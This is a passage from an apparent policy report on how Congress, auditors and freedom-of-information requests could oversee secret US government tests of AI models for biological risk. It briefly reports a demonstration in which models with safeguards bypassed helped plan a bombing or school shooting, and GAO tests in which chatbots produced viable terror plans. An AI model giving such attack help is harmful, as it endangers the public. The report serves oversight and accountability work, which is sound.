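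Congress has more leverage through its control of spending. In the defense policy act for 2026, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Defense Secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Cutting CAISI's budget would make little sense, because it would punish the testers for a halt that White House officials reportedly ordered. Placing a condition on the budget of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would pressure one of those officials. Congress could also offer CAISI more money in return for publication. Kratsios told the Science Committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

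The strongest tool is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Blaze's *Inside the Langley showdown over JFK and MK-Ultra secrets* (2026), an opinion column in a conservative outlet, describes a recent example. In May a CIA officer, James Erdman, testified under a Senate subpoena despite his agency's objections. He said that six of the seven technical experts in a CIA review of the origins of COVID-19 had favored the laboratory-leak explanation, and that managers had then rewritten the assessment. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". The public cannot tell whether Erdman was right without seeing the drafts of the assessment.

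Subpoenas are hard to enforce against the executive branch. Congress can refer an official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. After a two-year delay, a finding about an AI model's biological risk would be mostly out of date.

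The majority normally controls subpoenas too. A law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, demand information from an agency without the chair's consent. The courts have not settled whether those members can enforce such a demand. Democrats will not need this law for long, because they will run the committees in both chambers from January 2027.

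### Which committees can see what

CAISI belongs to NIST, so the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee it. House rules make the Science Committee responsible for reviewing the government's "nonmilitary research and development", most of which is public. The committee can receive classified results, but no general rule requires CAISI to share them unprompted.

The House and Senate intelligence committees are better placed to learn about these assessments. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the heads of intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees also have secure rooms and cleared staff who follow the same agencies for years. This reporting duty covers the NSA. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so it does not have to report to the committees even when it tests a model in a classified facility.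 NSA officials might also argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity.

Congressional aides, unlike members, need clearances, and each office can have only a few cleared aides. A member of the Science Committee might therefore have to read a secret biological result without help from the aide who knows the most biology.

Oversight of a decision about one model can also be split between committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls, so its members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of them, about the June order against Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessments were the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He did not make clear whether CAISI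 had found the risk he was describing. The answer matters because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly of its safeguards. However, a different committee had the best claim to CAISI's records.

The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House would make this harder, because presidents of both parties have often refused to let White House staff testify. Committees could still question Kratsios and Cairncross, whose posts require Senate confirmation. According to Reuters, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

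### What a closed briefing leaves out

Officials who give a closed briefing choose which tests to describe. Few members have the training to notice what is missing, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Members cannot take the slides to a virologist afterwards. The rules can be even stricter. When two House members went to CIA headquarters in May to ask about files on the Kennedy assassination, they had to leave their phones behind and could not bring aides or notepads, according to The Blaze.

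Briefings also favor vivid examples. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about cyber risks in separate classified sessions, Anews reported. Committee members also watched a demonstration of how models with their safeguards bypassed could help someone plan a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary". Such a demonstration can show that a model will answer a dangerous question, but it does not measure uplift.

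Members without scientific training can still ask useful questions, such as how many tests the agency ran, which version of the model it used, how people without the model performed, what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether any of the testers disagreed with it. If the briefers cannot answer, members have reason to be less confident in the finding.

But a legislator who finds an assessment unconvincing cannot explain why in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not describe the interpretation. The public learned what he meant two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk. A legislator who heard a weak biological finding would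 be in the same position, and voters would have to decide whether to trust the legislator or the agency without seeing the evidence.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. The intelligence committees can vote to release classified information they hold. If the president objects, the full chamber can then decide. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 for a memo about FBI surveillance, but President Trump supported the release. The procedure would be much harder to use against a president who wanted to keep a finding secret.

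### What members asked for in 2026

Members of Congress sent four letters seeking information in the summer of 2026. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the first, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, sent the second. Five Democratic senators sent the third, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent the fourth.

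| Letter | Main requests | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June, Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and Lieu to Lutnick | The legal and factual basis for the export controls; the technical evaluations behind them; test results for comparable models | 26 June | Kessler answered some of the questions at the July hearing |
| 26 June, Budd to Cairncross and Kratsios | That CAISI keep its role and publish its research "to the extent possible" | None | CAISI had still not resumed publishing assessments of American models in November |
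| 3 August, Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly to senior officials | The current policy on limiting access to advanced models, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary | 30 days | The testing framework was still secret in October |
| 13 August, Khanna to Lutnick | The reasons for removing two CAISI directors, taking down details of testing agreements and blocking assessments; plans for testing Chinese models | 1 September | No public reply is known |

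The House letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), is the most useful template. Its 12 questions include who prepared the evaluations, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. If a rival model has the same capability, a finding is a poor reason to restrict only one company. The members also offered to meet in a classified session, so the department could not cite secrecy as a reason not to reply.

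Their deadline fell on the day the department let selected organizations use Mythos again, and the controls ended four days later. Kessler answered one of their procedural questions when he testified in July. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary. He told Congress little about the evidence itself, other than that the government makes its own assessments.

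Budd's request was much milder. In his letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI's public work on security flaws in Chinese models and supported a role for the NSA. He did not ask why publication had stopped or request any of the withheld assessments. This may have been a sensible way for a Republican to approach a Republican White House, but officials could ignore the letter without refusing anything specific.

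The five senators came closest to requesting a workable form of disclosure: an unclassified reply with a classified annex, which would have let officials make the policy public while protecting secrets. According to MeriTalk, the senators also said that a reliable process for evaluating advanced models needs a basis in law.

Khanna asked directly for the reasons for the halt, but much of his letter concerns Chinese propaganda. He pointed out that, under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but had reportedly stopped including such results. Neither he nor Budd asked about biology. The House letter covered models that officials had restricted over a cyber concern.

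In October, two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In November, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the testing center and got only a general statement about Trump's AI policy.

### What the bills would require

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that Executive Order 14409 leaves gaps in oversight. She objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role, and provides no way to obtain the criteria or results through information requests. She is right about the summary. The other two gaps matter less than she suggests, because an executive order cannot cancel the laws that let GAO audit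 agencies and let the public request records. But those laws mostly help people who already know what to ask for. If agencies had to report their tests, Congress would also learn about ones it had never heard of.

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is the bill that has advanced furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with members of both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. It would put the testing center into law, with $20 million a year. One clause would require the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, under which the center would run "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate", for risks that include biological threats (House Science Committee, 2026). This would give biological evaluations a clear legal basis, which the executive order does not. But the clause does not define when a classified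 evaluation is appropriate, and it does not itself require the director to send results to Congress or publish them.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft on 4 June, is much broader. Several of its provisions would move information about risk:

- Large developers would publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks, and private auditors licensed by CAISI would check that they complied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would send their reports to CAISI. The public would get the companies' own accounts, which might cover biology, but this provision would not give it the government's findings.
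- CAISI would evaluate AI systems and receive $100 million a year for three years, as FedScoop reported. The money would pay for more biological evaluations without obliging anyone to disclose the results.
- The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of American and foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A director who can report only through the Secretary would find it hard to tell Congress something the Secretary wanted to keep quiet.
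- GAO would evaluate how well federal agencies are adopting AI, which is a different subject from what models can do for an attacker.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said in June that many observers did not expect the draft to pass. The draft's text on CAISI comes from a separate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, so that part could still advance on its own. Establishing the center in law would make it harder to abolish, but an official could still withhold its reports unless the law also required that Congress receive them.

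The November bill that would require developers to submit models to the NSA might get biological findings to Congress indirectly, since the NSA already reports to the intelligence committees. The public would still not see those findings. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill.

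Expert witnesses have focused on what CAISI should test. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee that CAISI should have the authority and money to decide which specialized biological models are dangerous (Pannu, 2025). She said these models, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences, had not received the same testing as chatbots. Under her proposal, CAISI would review its list of worrying capabilities at least every six months. She also noted that no federal law requires developers to report their own safety results to CAISI.

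None of Pannu's five main recommendations would require CAISI to report its findings to Congress. They would still make such a requirement more valuable, because a report is of little use if nobody has tested the most worrying models. CAISI could also publish the six-monthly list, in general terms, in its report.

All these bills must pass by early January or be reintroduced in the new Congress. Little time remains because the House was in recess from September through the midterm elections, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported.

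### The British comparison

UK AISI is part of a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A House of Commons committee oversees that department and can question the institute's staff in public, but its members do not normally see secret intelligence. Parliament gets access to secret intelligence mainly through the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates the committee's nine members from both houses, and Parliament appoints them.

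Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees Britain's three main intelligence agencies, along with other security work listed in an agreement with the prime minister. Ministers can refuse to give it some sensitive information. It must send its reports to the prime minister before publication, and the prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The committee finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019, but Boris Johnson did not clear it until the day after the December election, and it was published in July 2020.

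A secret finding by UK AISI, like one by CAISI, could escape legislative oversight. The Commons committee familiar with the institute may not be able to see the finding, and the intelligence committee, which can see secret material, may have no authority over the institute. The intelligence committee has complained for years that governments have moved security work into ordinary departments without updating the agreement that sets the committee's remit.

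In practice, the British public has recently learned more than the American public because UK AISI still publishes. In December 2025 it chose to release a report on trends in what advanced models can do, including in chemistry and biology. If ministers told it to stop publishing, as White House officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commons committee could complain but could not easily obtain the unpublished results.

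### A workable reporting duty

Congress could close much of the American gap with a few paragraphs added to H.R. 9363 or to the annual defense act, which is harder for a president to veto. The duty should apply to any agency that runs a biological evaluation, so that officials could not avoid it by moving the work from CAISI to the White House or the NSA. It would have five parts:

- A fixed schedule. The agency would report every six months, even if it had run no tests. Silence would then mean that it had missed a deadline, and Congress could hold back part of the responsible office's budget until the report arrived.
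- A public summary. This would give the number of models tested, the type of each test, the threshold, and how many models crossed it. It need not name a model unless the government had restricted it.
- A classified annex with the full results. It would go to the committees that oversee NIST as well as the intelligence committees, and each would need at least one cleared aide with scientific training. For every item in the annex, officials would have to say whether they were withholding it as classified, as a company secret or as an information hazard.
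- Stated confidence. The agency would say how sure it was of each conclusion and why, including the number of participants, the range of uncertainty and any dissent among the testers.
- Notice of use. If officials relied on a finding to restrict a model, they would tell the committees within 48 hours and the public within a week. They would name the legal authority, the version tested and who ran the test, and say whether anyone independent had reviewed the result.

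The public summary could be short. A hypothetical one might say that the agency tested nine models in six months, that one crossed the threshold for helping novices, and that the agency has only moderate confidence in this result because the trial had 60 participants. Attackers would learn nothing useful from this, but legislators would know there was a finding to ask about, and specialists would know the trial was small.

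Under such a law, the committees would have received notice of the June export controls by 14 June and the public would have been told by 19 June, while both models were still offline. The administration would have had to say whether the evidence came from CAISI, Amazon or somewhere else, which Kessler still had not made clear a month later.

Developers who lend their models voluntarily might object that even an anonymous summary could embarrass them. Because there are only a few leading companies, readers may guess which model crossed the threshold. When the numbers are very small, the agency could combine results over a longer period, but it should not leave a model that crossed the threshold out of the count for long. Congress would also have to state in the law that a nondisclosure agreement cannot keep results from its committees, or companies could use such agreements to get around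 the duty to report them.

Officials could technically comply but disclose little by putting almost everything in the annex or claiming moderate confidence in every result. Legislators would see the annex and could object to how much it contained, but most could not tell whether the testers' confidence was justified. Legislators could ask a panel with security clearances to read the annex and publish its opinion alongside the next summary.

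## Inspectors general and government auditors

Legislators who read a classified annex see only what the agency chose to include. An inspector general, an official inside a US agency with legal powers to audit and investigate it, can read the working records behind the annex. In many cases GAO, the audit arm of Congress, can too. Auditors are good at finding out whether officials did what they claimed, but they are less well equipped to judge the quality of a virology test.

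### Records, witnesses and subpoenas

Congress set out the powers of inspectors general in a 1978 act. An inspector general is entitled to all records available to the department that relate to its programs, and only a law that expressly mentions inspectors general can limit this right. A nondisclosure agreement with an AI company is only a contract, so the Commerce Department's inspector general should be able to read test results that CAISI has promised a developer it will keep confidential. Inspectors general can also take statements under oath, go directly to the head of the department, and hire outside experts.

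An inspector general's right to records is weaker when another department holds them. If an Energy Department laboratory ran part of a test for CAISI and kept the transcripts, Commerce's inspector general would have to request them, and Energy would have to provide them only "insofar as is practicable" and if its own rules allowed it. Energy's inspector general could demand the same transcripts, so the two offices would do better to audit the test together.

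An inspector general can subpoena a developer's documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but must use other procedures to get documents from federal agencies. If someone in the department unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the department's head, but this does little good if the head ordered the refusal. A stronger remedy, for serious problems, is a report that the head must pass to Congress within seven days.

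Agencies can discipline current employees who refuse to answer an inspector general's questions, but former employees can usually decline. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) backed a bill to let inspectors general subpoena testimony. The general law still lets them subpoena only documents and other evidence, although the Defense Department's inspector general can separately subpoena witnesses. Chris Fall, who was CAISI's director at the time of the June export controls, has since left, so Commerce's inspector general could read his official emails but could not compel him to explain them.

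The U.S. Code requires an inspector general to post a recommendation for corrective action online within three days after it is final, and allows the inspector general to send it to any member of Congress who asks. A member of the minority whose letters go unanswered could still get an audit's recommendations this way. But the inspector general may not publish legally protected information, so the public version of an audit of classified tests could be very short. The department must decide how to respond to each recommendation within six months and complete that response within 12 months. If it misses the second deadline, the inspector general reports that to Congress but cannot force the department to act.

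### Who can stop an audit

Normally, neither the head of a department nor the head's deputy may prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, according to the text of the act published by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). Congress made exceptions for several departments that handle national secrets. The Defense Secretary can stop an audit that needs access to intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees, and the Secretary has another 30 to give them his reasons. Congress might therefore wait two months to learn why an audit was stopped, and it would not learn what the auditors would have found.

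If the Secretary of Homeland Security blocks an audit or investigation by the department's inspector general, the Secretary must put the reasons in writing, and the inspector general sends them to Congress within 30 days. If the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the CIA blocks one by their own inspector general, they must notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

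When the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. A biological evaluation could therefore involve several inspectors general.

| Body | Its part in testing or in the decisions that follow | Inspector general | Can the department's head stop an audit on security grounds? |
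|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and Commerce's export-control bureau | Tests models; administers export controls | Commerce | No |
| National laboratories | Supply scientists and secure facilities | Energy | No |
| National Institutes of Health | Supplies biomedical expertise | Health and Human Services | No |
| CISA and the biological threat offices | Help build the classified benchmark; assess biological threats | Homeland Security | Yes |
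| NSA | Designates covered models | Defense, and the NSA's own | Yes, the Defense Secretary can stop the Defense inspector general |
| Treasury Department | Helps build the classified benchmark | Treasury | Yes |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Its director leads the Super Intelligence Force | Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | Yes |
| White House offices | Direct AI policy; may take in CAISI officials | None | No audit to stop |

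The Commerce Department's inspector general is unusually well placed to audit CAISI. The Commerce Secretary has no special power to stop such an audit, even if it concerns classified tests. The inspector general also covers the bureau that administers export controls, and so could compare what CAISI found in June with what the department said when it restricted Anthropic's models.

The November bill on mandatory NSA reviews would weaken this check because it would put biological evaluations in a department whose head can stop an audit. Congress could avoid this by requiring CAISI to keep a full copy of the record.

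### The gap at the White House

None of the White House offices involved in AI testing, including those run by Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, has its own inspector general.

Under the informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described, CAISI's staff would still work for the Commerce Department, and the department's inspector general could question them and read what they sent to the White House. But suppose CAISI reported moderate confidence that a model gave novices uplift, and a White House adviser told the president that the model was safe. The inspector general could obtain CAISI's report, but could only ask the White House for the adviser's notes. If CAISI's staff had reported by telephone, there might be no written report to compare with the advice, and the inspector general would have to rely on the staff's memories.

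If three senior CAISI officials moved to the White House as planned, they would no longer be Commerce employees, and the department's inspector general would have no right to see anything they wrote in their new jobs unless they sent a copy back to Commerce. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community might claim some authority over the Super Intelligence Force because the Director of National Intelligence leads it. But that office covers the director's intelligence responsibilities, and the White House could argue that coordinating federal work on AI is a different job.

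CAISI could reduce the problem by completing a signed report and filing it at the Commerce Department before briefing anyone at the White House. Congress could require this and could also give Commerce's inspector general the right to obtain any White House record that changes or summarizes a CAISI finding. A president would probably resist the second measure on constitutional grounds.

### What the Government Accountability Office can reach

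GAO can examine some White House offices. In 2024 it criticized the National Cyber Director's office for lacking ways to measure whether the national cybersecurity strategy was working. If an office withholds records, GAO can formally demand them and then sue. The president or his budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that the records fall into certain categories, such as internal deliberations, and that disclosure would seriously impair the government's operations.

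GAO's best-known lawsuit for White House records was its 2002 case against Vice President Dick Cheney over his energy task force. A judge ruled that the head of GAO had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that GAO can go to court for records, but an AI finding could still no longer be useful by the time a lawsuit over it ended.

Many GAO auditors have high-level clearances and regularly review classified weapons programs. Intelligence agencies are harder for GAO to audit. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 intelligence directive tells the agencies to cooperate with GAO in general, but lets them withhold information about such matters as sources, methods and covert action. GAO has done little work at the CIA since the early 1960s. GAO also does not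 always use the access it has. David Walker, then the head of GAO, told senators in 2008 that GAO had space at the NSA but did not use it because Congress was not requesting audits there.

GAO gives requests from a committee's ranking member, its senior minority member, the same priority as requests from the chair. As ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Maggie Hassan requested GAO's 2026 tests of AI chatbots, according to MeriTalk. Zoe Lofgren, who got no formal answers from the Commerce Department, could request an audit of CAISI in the same way.

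### The BioWatch audit

GAO has already audited one government claim about biological attacks that was hard for outsiders to test. The claim concerned BioWatch, a DHS system for detecting germs released into the air in an attack. At the time of the audit, BioWatch had about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas. Workers took the collectors' filters to laboratories, which tested them for DNA from five dangerous organisms and could raise an alarm 12 to 36 hours after a collector picked one up. The system had cost more than $1 billion, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats.

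DHS officials told GAO auditors that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, meaning one that would make at least 10,000 people ill. For *Biosurveillance* (2015), the auditors asked for the test plans, test results and computer models behind this claim. They interviewed staff at the laboratories involved and hired specialists in microbiology, biological detection and the behavior of airborne particles.

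They found that DHS had never decided how sensitive a collector needed to be for the whole system to detect an attack of that size. DHS had commissioned four main tests, but without that requirement nobody could tell whether the results were good enough. Testing an AI model for biological risk without setting a threshold creates a similar problem.

The tests also differed from a real attack. Only one of the four covered the whole process from air collector to laboratory result, and it used killed versions of four of the five organisms, in a chamber without the smoke, dust and pollution of city air. None of the tests covered a network of collectors spread across a city. DHS could not release live germs in a city, so some of these limits were unavoidable, but GAO thought the department could have made the tests more realistic.

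DHS officials said computer models filled the gap. GAO found that one set of models described hypothetical systems with ideally placed collectors and did not use the results of the four tests. Another set, which helped officials decide where to put the collectors, used an older test result for only one of the five organisms. The models also relied on single estimates of how many germs would make a person ill, although the best estimates for anthrax came from studies of other primates and were very uncertain. If anthrax is more infectious than DHS assumed, a smaller release could cause 10,000 illnesses, and BioWatch would be more likely to miss it.

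The auditors also found a misleading comparison. DHS had considered an automated system that would cost $96 million a year to run, and compared it with the existing system running three times a day, which would have cost $205 million. But the existing system normally ran once a day and cost $85 million, so the new one would have added $11 million a year, not counting the cost of buying it. DHS had some reason to compare it with more frequent use of the old system, because the new one would have tested the air six to eight times a day. But anyone who saw only that comparison would have expected annual costs to fall.

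Even GAO did not see all of the work on where to put the collectors, which was scattered across unpublished reports and spreadsheets. The auditors reviewed examples that DHS had picked and relied on officials to describe the rest. An AI testing center that kept poor records could limit an audit in the same way without refusing any request.

GAO finished its report in October 2015 and published it a month later. The report described what each test had measured, where it took place, which substitutes for live germs the testers used and what was wrong with the results. Its account of the tests left out the concentrations that BioWatch could detect, which might have helped an attacker stay below them, but readers could still follow the whole argument.

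The auditors concluded that DHS lacked the evidence to say BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, not that the system was incapable of doing so. They advised the department not to pursue upgrades until it had that evidence. DHS generally agreed. The findings also reached specialists outside government when GAO's chief scientist presented them at a National Academies workshop, where a DHS official replied.

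### Auditing a biological evaluation

An audit of a biological evaluation could establish four things without much scientific expertise:

- Whether the testers followed the protocol. Auditors would compare the dated plan with the computer logs to see which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they gave it, and whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the score.
- Whether the records are complete. Logs of access to the model would show how many tests took place. If there were ten tests and only one report, officials would have to account for the other nine.
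- Whether the result reached decision-makers unchanged. Auditors would line up the testers' report, later drafts and briefing slides, and find out who removed a caveat and why.
- Whether officials had grounds to classify the result. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to hide an error or avoid embarrassment.

Inspectors general have experience checking whether officials keep too much secret. A 2010 law required those in departments that classify information to do so twice. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that officials had wrongly marked some unclassified information as classified, but found no sign that this was widespread. The same year, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the department's policies and practices for classified information needed improvement. A similar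 review of CAISI would need to cover unclassified findings too.

Auditors would need virologists and AI testers to judge whether the test was well designed. In the BioWatch audit, one of GAO's experts noticed that testers had used unsuitable equipment to measure airborne particles in an outdoor demonstration and had run it at wind speeds that were too low. An ordinary auditor could have confirmed that the demonstration took place and followed its plan, and still missed both faults. Inspectors general can pay for this kind of help, and a cleared panel could also provide it.

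GAO's chatbot tests had the same limit. Anthropic questioned whether they proved that AI gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that testing people with and without AI would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure whether chatbots save an attacker time, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The tests therefore did not measure uplift. GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that outside experts confirmed the explosives would detonate.

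Audits are slow, too. The BioWatch audit took 22 months. The chatbot audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). By the time GAO released its findings in November, Google could reply that the tests had involved earlier models. An audit is therefore a poor way to decide whether to release a particular model, but it is better suited to checking whether a testing office can be trusted to test the next one. An inspector general who finds an urgent problem can issue a short alert before finishing the audit.

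Neither GAO nor any inspector general seems to have published an audit of CAISI's evaluations or of other federal work on AI biological risk, though such an audit could be unfinished or classified. GAO's chatbot tests examined companies' products, which FedScoop called a departure from the agency's usual reviews of government functions.

Inspectors general have recently spent much of their effort on how their own departments use AI. An Agriculture Department audit found that 73 of 82 uses of AI had no security authorization (Jamison, *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems*, 2026). The Small Business Administration's inspector general told that agency to set up an AI governance board (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). In July, the inspector general for Health and Human Services began checking whether the department's AI tools met federal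 requirements, including NIST's guidance on AI risk (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework*). These audits show that the offices can examine AI programs, but they do not cover what a model could do for an attacker.

### The January 2025 removals

A president can remove an inspector general, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice, in short emails that cited "changing priorities". Those dismissed included the inspectors general for Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, whose departments all have staff on the TRAINS Taskforce, but not the one for Homeland Security.

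Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The law can therefore delay a removal and make the president explain it, but it cannot stop a president who is determined to replace an inspector general.

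The offices kept working under deputies and acting leaders, and the Agriculture Department's critical 2026 audit came from an office whose leader Trump had dismissed. But criticizing a department's AI security is much less risky than reporting that White House officials changed a finding about a biological weapon. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid that subject, and outsiders would not easily notice that no audit had been started.

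The head of GAO is better protected than an inspector general. The head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a limited set of reasons. But the president chooses each new head, subject to Senate confirmation, and the last full term ended in December 2025. For an audit that might embarrass the White House, a request to GAO is probably safer than relying on an inspector general alone. A joint audit would be better still, since an inspector general has stronger rights to a department's records and GAO is harder to punish for its findings.

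## Freedom-of-information requests for the tests and their rules

Outsiders cannot order an audit, but anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The requester does not have to give a reason or be an American citizen. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and a judge decides whether the refusal was lawful. The Act covers only records that already exist, so a requester cannot use it to make officials answer questions.

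### From request to lawsuit

A requester writes to the agency that holds the records and describes them well enough for its staff to find them. The agency has 20 working days to say whether it will comply, and can generally take ten more in unusual circumstances. If the requester asks for faster handling because the matter is urgent, the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days. A requester whose request is refused normally appeals within the agency before suing. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), an elections nonprofit, relied on this rule in an unrelated suit in August.

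Suing does not guarantee a quick answer. The nonprofit US Right to Know sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2025, and in August 2026 it was still asking for evidence that would justify what the office had withheld (US Right to Know, *Joint Status Report*, 2026).

In court, the agency has to prove that it may withhold a record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained that judges consider the question afresh and read the Act's exemptions narrowly. But the requester has to argue about documents that only the other side has read. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, faced this problem when he sued for government reports on personnel management. In 1973 an appeals court ruled that the agency had to itemize and justify what it was withholding. The resulting list, now called a Vaughn index, describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding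 it.

If the index is too vague, the judge can order a better one or examine the records privately (in camera review). Congress made clear in 1974 that judges may do this even with classified records, but they do not have to, and they often rely on officials' sworn statements instead. A judge who reads a virology question alone may be unable to tell how dangerous it is, and the requester's experts cannot help because they have not seen it.

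Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, it can withhold the exempt part only if it reasonably expects disclosure to cause the kind of harm the exemption is meant to prevent, or if another law forbids disclosure.

### The exemptions that matter for AI tests

The Act has nine exemptions. Four of them are likely to come up in a dispute over an AI evaluation:

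- **Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. Judges can reject a classification, but they usually defer to officials' predictions of harm. In 2012 a district judge ordered the US Trade Representative's office to release a classified negotiating paper because he found its explanation of the harm implausible. An appeals court reversed him the next year.
- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law keeps secret. A 1959 law, for example, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. If Congress moved biological evaluations to the NSA, as the November bill proposes, even unclassified results would become very hard to obtain.
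- **Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone outside it. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. It is enough that a company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under a promise of confidentiality. The company normally gets a chance to object before release, and can sue to prevent it.
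- **Exemption 5** protects certain internal documents, including legal advice, communications with the president, and the drafts and recommendations that come before a decision. The protection for deliberation does not extend to rules that an agency has adopted and is applying.

None of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act covers information hazards as such. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use the exemption for personnel matters to withhold maps showing how far damage from an explosion at an ammunition base would reach. The Court suggested that the government could classify such information or use other exemptions. Officials who want to protect dangerous test questions therefore have a good reason to classify them, and may be tempted to classify the rest of the report too.

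### The suit for the framework

Protect Democracy's lawsuit is the main test so far of how the Act applies to federal AI reviews. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury Department, and the Commerce bureau that administers export controls. It asked for the text of the voluntary framework completed under the June executive order, the framework's legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate on software flaws.

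The nonprofit's counsel described the agencies' replies in sworn testimony, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). The cyber director's office answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". It had received 13 new requests between April and June but had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the nonprofit to paste the text into an email. The other two agencies had not acknowledged the request by 1 September.

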